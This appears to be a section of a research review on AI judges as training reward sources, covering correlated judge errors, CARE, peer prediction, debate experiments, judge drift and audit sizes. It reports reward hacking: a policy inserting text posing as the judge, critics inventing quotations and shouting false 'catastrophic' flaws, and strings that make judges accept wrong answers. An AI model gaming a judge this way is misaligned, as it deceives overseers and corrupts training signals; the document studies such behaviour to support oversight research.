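Here r is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs of judges. To calculate it, an auditor marks each judge's wrong answers 1 and right answers 0, then correlates these lists for each pair. The formula uses errors instead of votes because votes also correlate when both judges are right, which does no harm.

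The formula follows from how averages vary. The average of n unrelated errors has 1/n of the variance of a single error. If the errors are correlated, the average has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of that variance, which is what a smaller number of independent judges would give. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 2.0

Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 2.3.

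### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations in four tests of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. The trusted label for each item in these three datasets was the majority verdict of 100 people. The fourth test used pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with a definite right answer. Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges kept their error rates but erred independently.

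| Dataset | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli chose the best member by its score on the same items. Still, a developer who has audited each judge against trusted labels will usually know which one is best, and may get better results by using it alone.

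On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong.

Choosing judges from different developers doesn't make their errors independent. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

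Some of the shared errors on MNLI may be differences of interpretation. The 100 people often disagreed about these items, and at least 80 of them agreed on a label for only 179 items. The judges also labelled sentences contradictory much more often than people did, so they may apply that label more broadly. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clear items and even fewer on RewardBench.

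### Correcting for shared errors

A developer could keep the panel but weight the judges' votes instead of counting them equally. Dawid and Skene's method does this, assuming that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. On Kohli's panel, it scored slightly below a simple majority vote on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly above it on AlphaNLI (89.5%).

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, drop that assumption. In their model, each judge's score depends on the output's true quality and on hidden factors that sway several judges at once, such as a liking for length. CARE estimates these factors from the way the judges' scores vary together, without trusted labels. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, takes the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix and splits it into two parts:

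inverse covariance = S − L

S is mostly zeros and records direct links between particular pairs of judges. L is a matrix built from a few factors that affect many judges. CARE-SVD assumes that the strongest factor in L is quality, and gives the most weight to the judges whose scores follow that factor most closely. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups, with no direct links between groups, and works out the hidden factors from how the groups' scores vary together.

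Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot replies, the average error fell from 0.851 points with a majority vote to 0.623 with CARE-SVD. They highlight this 26.8% reduction, but a plain average of the scores already brought the error down to 0.686, and CARE-SVD's error was 9% lower than that. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets of verdicts and preferences, by 3 to 21 percentage points, while CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three of them.

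CARE-SVD's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores have in common. If every judge's scores depend more on length than on correctness, CARE-SVD will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk. The risk is real in training, because a policy that exploits the panel produces outputs that score well for reasons other than quality.

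In one experiment with CARE, judges compared a reference answer with a worthless reply, such as a single semicolon or the word "Solution". A majority vote accepted the semicolon 44% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. CARE-Tensor reduced the rate for "Solution" only from 56% to 37%, and four of the six worthless replies still passed at least 37% of the time.

Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other ways of weighting votes, but didn't test it. If all nine judges vote for the same wrong label, no set of positive weights can change the result. But numerical scores contain more information than votes, and Zhao's smaller judges had more room for improvement, so the two papers' results are compatible.

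### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a judge when its report helps predict what another judge will report. The reasoning is that a truthful, informed report contains information about the world, and therefore about what other informed judges will report. Economists developed the method in the 2000s to get people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes using it to evaluate and train language models.

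Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and two judges each recognise whether an answer is correct 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. If the first judge thinks an answer is correct, the second will think so too with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The scoring system turns the first judge's report into a forecast of whether the second judge will accept. "Accept" becomes a probability of 0.68, and "reject" becomes 0.32. The first judge's reward is 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If the first judge thinks the answer is correct and the second reports honestly, the first can expect a reward of 0.78 for accepting and 0.65 for rejecting, so honest reporting has the higher expected reward even without a trusted label for the answer.

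However, the reward measures how predictable the judges are to each other. If both accept everything, each earns 0.90. Later versions prevent this by taking how often two judges' verdicts match on the same answer and subtracting how often they match when each judges a different answer. Honest judges match 68% of the time on the same answer and 50% on different ones, so they earn 0.18. Judges that accept everything match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

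The improved version still fails if the judges share an error that depends on the answer. For example, if half the answers sound confident and both judges accept exactly those, their verdicts always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers. They then receive a reward of 0.50, nearly three times the reward for honest judgement, so training on this reward would strengthen the shared error. On the 29 MNLI items where Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong label, switching to the right label would have reduced a judge's reward.

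### The idea behind debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing positions before a judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning, which gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The judge would have to check only the disputed step, so debate could let the judge supervise work that they couldn't check as a whole.

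Debate depends on the dispute coming down to something the judge can check. An argument may be wrong even though no step looks wrong, which makes the mistake hard for the opponent and the judge to find. The judge may also be swayed by how the debaters argue.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. But the judge did nearly as well when two models each argued for one answer without seeing the other's arguments. The judge seems to have benefited from reading both cases but gained little from the rebuttals.

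### When an objection helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a judge without any training. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 and defended its solution. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as a critic and said whether it agreed with the solution and why, so the critic never had to argue for something it thought false. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

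The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted solutions that are correct and the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong solutions. The researchers also examined the judge's written reasoning, mostly in samples of the transcripts, to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself when its verdict was correct.

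| Solver and critic → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B → Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b → gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
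| Qwen3.5 35B → Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Giving the judge a simpler prompt reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points and its false-negative rate barely changed. This is useful for training because false positives are the errors a policy can learn to exploit.

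Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps the judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Because both conditions failed together, the five pairings can't show whether either is enough by itself. A developer can test both conditions in advance on a sample with trusted labels.

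The judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the opening statements. A single critique is therefore enough to label an answer, at least on tasks like these.

Debate may help human judges in cases where it doesn't help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for both a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single adviser, which argued for one statement, didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

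The people started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because about half of them, by design, began with a false belief about the topic. They had more room to improve than models that were already right 85% of the time. An accuracy of 57.6% would also be poor for a training reward.

Carro and colleagues also combined debate with panels of three to seven judges. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. When similar AI judges discussed a verdict, those in the minority switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were initially right than when they were initially wrong. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

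### Google DeepMind's training experiment

A critic that helps on fixed answers may stop helping once the policy adapts to the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its solutions. The judge didn't change during training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

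The same policy played both solver and critic, with different prompts. Each debate had four steps:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Longer critiques incur a penalty.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
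4. If r is the share of votes for the solution, the solver receives a reward of r and the critic 1 − r.

Repeated votes don't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, so that task falls to the critic.

The single-player baseline left out the critic, so the judge read only the solution. In another run, the researchers replaced the judge with a program that compared the final answer with the true one, to estimate how well the policy could do with perfect feedback. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

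| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, though this figure depends on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

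The difference was clearer later in training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while both accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the true answers fell. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

The baseline policy learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments in its solutions that posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to insert these comments, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

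Exploits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between the reward on training problems and on held-out ones was large when the policy was trained on the true answers, and much smaller when it was trained on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weakness may be the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the policy could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it on every other problem.

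### A weaker judge and methods that failed

To test whether debate would still work with a weaker judge, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. This weaker judge was exploited fastest when it worked alone, and adding a critic slowed the exploitation. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals.

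The arguments were poor. The weakened judge's critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it wrote in capital letters and made accusations. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why these exchanges still improved the training signal, but the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it read a reply.

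In another test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. With or without a critic, training on the judge's votes overcame this instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as with the normal prompt. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to overcome than a goal the model has learned, so this is only a weak test of whether debate can correct a misaligned model.

Several alternatives did no better than the judge alone:

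- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge picked the better of two solutions. The policy exploited this faster, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The solver had to write short, numbered steps that would be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.
- **Draws and fixed critics.** Debates that could end in a draw, or that used a critic that didn't learn, performed about the same as the judge alone or worse.

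Kenton and colleagues think the result for fixed critics suggests that the critic has to train alongside the solver. But the runs were preliminary, and the paper also cites another group's experiment in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

They also trained a critic using the true answers, keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Since the critic could learn to recognise errors, the difficulty was in convincing the judge, whose votes may be too noisy or too hard to change.

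### Critics that mislead the judge

Accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit because long critiques swayed the judge. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic" flaw. Prompting the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward of 1 − r always favoured attacking the solution.

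In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues reply that developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. The critic's job is to attack that answer as strongly as possible, and it may even lie if this teaches the solver to give correct answers. But they regard the critic's tricks as a serious limitation. A 150-word limit may leave no room to explain a subtle error, so the judge could accept a wrong solution.

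Training can still work with a misleading critic if J stays above zero. Suppose the critic's misleading arguments reduce the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 50%, and of wrong solutions from 20% to 10%. J falls from 0.70 to 0.40, but correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still pushes the solver toward correct solutions. If the critic caused the judge to accept both at the same rate, J would fall to zero and the solver would learn nothing useful.

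An experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) seems to fit this account. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to raise harsh, unfounded objections to every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Debate therefore increased exploitation of the judge in their experiment, though it reduced it in DeepMind's.

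Kenton and colleagues point to differences in design. The policy in the Wells experiment could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier dataset, and the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so both solver and critic had real skills to learn. That or the strict limit on critique length could explain the different outcomes. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time.

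### A small gain, and only in mathematics

A gain of 2.1 percentage points is small for a method that needs more training steps and makes training harder to manage. Half of each batch trained the critic, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable. Kenton and colleagues accept that the gain is modest but argue that keeping accuracy near its peak matters more. With the judge alone, a developer has to stop training when accuracy peaks, and can't tell when that is without true answers. This is a good argument because AI judges are needed mostly for tasks that lack true answers.

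The experiment covered only competition mathematics, so it is unknown how well the result carries over to such tasks. The researchers chose mathematics so that they could measure how often the judge was wrong. On questions of taste or value, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. However, the mathematics task was harder than necessary in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A flaw in the reasoning didn't prove that the answer was wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

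For tasks without true answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and measuring quality with a stronger one not used in training. Liu and colleagues used a similar design, and their policy learned to fool the stronger judge too. Kohli found that judges from different developers often share errors, so a test of debate on essays or research plans would also need expert labels for a sample of the final outputs.

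## Checking feedback again as the model changes

An audit measures a judge's error rates on the answers the model being trained gives at the time. Training changes those answers, so the rates can go out of date even if the judge stays the same.

Suppose the judge from the running example accepts 60% of answers after training, up from 48% before. With the error rates from the original audit, the correction formula gives

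true rate = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 57%

The policy appears to have improved from 40% correct to 57%. But suppose the false-positive rate has meanwhile risen from 20% to 40%, with the false-negative rate still at 10%. J is now 0.50, and the formula gives

true rate = (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 40%

The policy hasn't improved. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge still accepts 360 correct ones, but it now accepts 240 wrong ones instead of 120. Because 57% is a believable figure, only new trusted labels would reveal the mistake.

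The false-positive rate can double like this because it is an average over different kinds of wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers that are confident and neatly laid out, and 5% of all other wrong answers. If a fifth of the wrong answers are of the first kind, the false-positive rate is 20%. Training rewards those answers more often, so they become more common. Once they make up 47% of the wrong answers, the rate is 40%.

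### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

A judge's error rates can also drift without the policy exploiting anything, because as the policy improves it stops making the mistakes that are easiest to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B (a false-positive rate of 32%) but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B (a false-positive rate of 83%). J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so it was at most 0.17 for Qwen3 32B's answers.

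Stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect because these models tended to make one early error and then reason consistently from it, whereas weaker models often contradicted themselves. A better judge didn't solve this problem. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter strong models' answers, GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

The comparison is between different models, not stages in one policy's training, so it shows only what might happen as a policy improves. The 83% may also be too high. If the answer key contains mistakes, some correct answers will be marked wrong, and these make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak model's.

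False negatives depend more on the difficulty of the question. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A developer who gives the policy harder questions as it improves should therefore also expect more false negatives.

A model trained as a judge can also be less accurate on newer models' answers, because it learned from those of older models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then tested them on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. The judges had to pick the correct answer from two by the same model. All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer models'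 answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

New questions caused larger drops in accuracy. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points. An audit that reuses the judge's training questions will therefore tend to overstate the judge's accuracy.

Evidence from training is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a model for scoring reasoning steps that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. But in the MBPP study of loose test suites, the amount of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi regard drift as still a hypothesis for checkers and judges that have a reference answer.

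### A fixed reward source and a recalibrated one

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured drift during training and tested a remedy. Their policy, Qwen3.8 27B, proposed changes to how small language models are trained. Testing a proposal means training a model, and they estimate that testing every proposal in a typical run would cost over $16 million. Instead, they took the reward from GPT-6 Sol, which used the results of 100 earlier experiments to predict how much each proposal would help.

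In the first run, GPT-6 Sol had only those 100 results throughout. In the second, the researchers paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64, tested some of the policy's current proposals, and added the results to what GPT-6 Sol read. They tested 100 proposals in all, mainly those GPT-6 Sol rated highest. For the analysis, they extended both runs to 128 steps and updated the second a fourth time.

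They then tested proposals on tasks not used in training and measured how often the predictions ranked two proposals in the right order. With fixed records, this accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With updated records, it was still 61%. By the end, 55% of the proposals that the source with fixed records rated above their group's average were actually below it.

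The two runs produced different policies, so part of the gap could come from differences in their proposals. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals with both sets of records. At step 96, accuracy was 46% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

One proposal, to change how much text a model called NanoChat processes between updates, shows how the drift happened. The original records contained no example of this change, and GPT-6 Sol predicted that it would help when it actually did harm. In the run with fixed records, the change grew from about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the first update to the records included seven tests of the change, five of which made NanoChat worse. GPT-6 Sol then began to penalise the change, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

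Choosing highly rated proposals made a large difference:

| Real experiments used | Average measured gain |
|---|---|
| 100 at the start, then 100 highly rated proposals during training | 17.1 |
| 200 at the start, none during training | 14.8 |
| 100 at the start, then 100 random proposals during training | 10.8 |

The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The three updates took about 1,100 GPU hours, or $15,500 at the researchers' prices. The researchers report no repeat runs, so the gap between the first two rows could be partly luck. The poor result for random proposals came partly from one misleading experiment, in which a generally harmful change happened to help.

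Highly rated proposals are the best ones to test for correcting the reward source, because they include the overestimates that training is about to reinforce. But they are a poor sample for measuring its error rates, because they contain a larger share of overestimates than the policy's proposals as a whole. A developer who wants to do both needs a random sample for measurement and a separate sample of highly rated proposals for correction.

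### Benchmark accuracy and value in training

Since a judge's error rates change during training, its score on a fixed benchmark may say little about how well it will train a policy. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested this directly. Their benchmark has 2,000 answers to 1,000 questions, one correct and one wrong answer for each, and the judge sees the reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics with five different sources of reward:

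| Source of reward | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% |

Training with the two most accurate judges clearly improved the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before. Half the answers in the benchmark are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.62 for Qwen3 1.7B. Random errors at that rate should have slowed learning without reversing it. Either the judge's errors were systematic, or it was much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's.

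The systems rank differently on a harder version of the benchmark, made up of 1,000 answers on which five strong AI judges had split three to two. Math-Verify gets 76.0% on this version, ahead of GPT-4o at 72.6% and Qwen3 4B at 72.4%. But 709 of the answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would get 70.9%. Selecting answers this way also puts AI judges at a disadvantage, because at least two of the five had misjudged each one.

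The xVerify model mentioned earlier is highly accurate but brought little benefit in training. *xVerify* (2025) reports that even its smallest version beat every other method except GPT-4o on the developers' own tests. On VerifyBench, that version scores 82.5%, well below GPT-4o mini at 92.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 92.0%, 25 points above Math-Verify. Its advantage over Math-Verify as a reward may be small because the policy learned to put answers in the box that Math-Verify reads, so some of the errors that lower Math-Verify's benchmark score matter less as training goes on.

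A less accurate judge can also train better policies, as in the earlier example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and Joshi also describe a reward model that withstood deliberate attacks in testing, but which a policy exploited during training. A benchmark can rule out a very poor judge, but to choose between good ones, a developer needs to do a short training run with each and then get trusted labels for the resulting answers.

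### How many labels a repeat audit needs

The most dependable way to detect drift is to have experts label a random sample of the policy's current answers. Only wrong answers can reveal a change in the false-positive rate. Suppose the old rate, p₀, is known to be 20%, and the auditor wants to notice a rise to a new rate, p₁, of 30%. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise, the number of wrong answers needed is

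n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

= (1.645 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.458)² / 0.10² ≈ 109

In the running example 60% of answers are wrong, so finding 109 wrong ones takes about 180 labels. The number changes greatly with the size of the rise and the quality of the policy:

| Rise in false-positive rate | Wrong answers needed | Labels if 40% of answers are correct | Labels if 90% are correct |
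|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 418 | about 700 | about 4,200 |
| 20% to 30% | 109 | about 180 | about 1,100 |
| 20% to 40% | 29 | about 50 | about 290 |

About 50 labels would probably have caught the drift described at the start of this section. As a policy improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so checking the judge takes more labels.

An auditor could label 200 answers, about 120 of which would be wrong, and raise an alarm if the judge had accepted 32 or more of the wrong ones. At ten minutes per answer, this takes about 33 hours of expert time. The judge's old rate of accepting wrong answers usually comes from an audit with its own sampling error, and allowing for that error roughly doubles the number of wrong answers needed, to about 230 per audit. Over ten audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm with a second sample before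 stopping a training run.

### A second judge kept out of training

A second judge costs much less than experts and can check far more answers. The developer runs it on a sample of the policy's outputs at regular intervals but never uses its verdicts as a reward. If the pass rate rises under the training judge but not under the second judge, the policy may be exploiting the training judge.

Answers on which judges disagree are good candidates for expert labels. In the harder version of VerifyBench, human annotators found that 71% of the disputed answers were wrong. Agreement is less informative because judges often share errors and a policy can learn to fool a judge it never trained against, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that a stronger policy's mistakes may also be harder for a second judge to detect. A second judge's verdicts can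 help decide when to pay for expert labels, but they can't replace those labels.

For a rule-based checker, a second judge only needs to check rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small model during training, which gives a running estimate of the false-negative rate. The estimate can't show whether the false-positive rate has changed.

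### Retraining the judge

Once an audit shows that a judge has become less accurate, the developer can train it on newer answers. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on older models' answers. Both sets of judges took the same test, so the comparison isolates the effect of outdated training data. The retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points of accuracy on older answers, and sometimes gained.

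The developer may not have to train a new judge from scratch. When Singh and colleagues gave the old judges further training on newer answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers. The third was 3.3 points behind.

None of the answers in that study came from a policy trained to satisfy the judge, but Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that used such a policy. Researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Retraining reduced the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so the judges still had weaknesses that a policy could find.

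Every update to the judge changes its errors, so the previous audit no longer applies. Lin and colleagues kept the reward source fixed between updates, which makes it possible to audit each version. Labels used to retrain a judge shouldn't also be used to test it, since it will do better on examples it has learned from than on new ones.

### Outside checks on a few items

An expert's label for one output loses its value when the policy stops producing similar outputs, but a trusted answer to a question stays valid however the policy changes. When training questions have definite answers, it may therefore be better to spend the budget on reliable answers to some of them than on labelling individual outputs.

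This works well when the answer key would otherwise come from a majority vote of the policy's own outputs. JURY-RL, the Lean-proof method described earlier, needs one proof per question instead of a check on every output. However, Gupta and Joshi report that only 84.5% of the answers JURY-RL certified were correct. The errors probably arise when a model translates the question and answer into Lean.

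In the earlier comparison of targeted and random labels, from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a limited number of checks did more good where the reward was likely to be wrong, as they did with the proposals tested by Lin and colleagues. The policy still supplied its own labels for the 80% of questions that weren't checked, so the results don't show that targeted checks would work against a judge with an exploitable fault.

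An outside check can help even when it is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers a software tool approved were correct. Giving approved answers more weight in a majority vote still improved results in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse, probably because the tool rejected many correct answers.

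### What developers do and what they could report

As described earlier, the developers of Avalon-M1, Beam and DeepSeekMath-V2 revised their feedback or training tasks as the model changed. Outsiders can judge how well such revisions work only if developers publish the error rates.

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe the checker or judge in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. Their survey proposes a reporting protocol:

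| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker or judge | Its version, settings and coverage, and separately, the system that graded the final results |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attempts to fool an AI judge |
| Training | The true reward alongside the training reward; the best and final versions of the policy; variation between runs |
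| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; questions newer than the model |
| Rewards without labels | How often the rewards are correct, as well as how often the labels are |
| Data | Audited reference answers, and the judge's verdicts and code |

The protocol includes a comparison with random rewards because a policy can improve even when the feedback carries no information. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. The protocol's call for testing more than one family also matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

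When the majority answer is used as the label, the rewards can be mostly accurate even if the labels are often wrong. In one study of majority voting, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly receive no reward. As training makes the model's answers more alike, more of them match the wrong majority, so the rewards can become less accurate even if the labels don't.

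Audits at the start and end are a sensible minimum for a published study, but the final audit comes too late to guide the training run. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the fixed source's overestimation rose sharply after step 64 of 128, so an audit at the end would have revealed the problem only after it had been getting worse for half the run. A developer who wants to stop or correct a run in time needs to audit at intervals, and more often when the pass rate is rising quickly.
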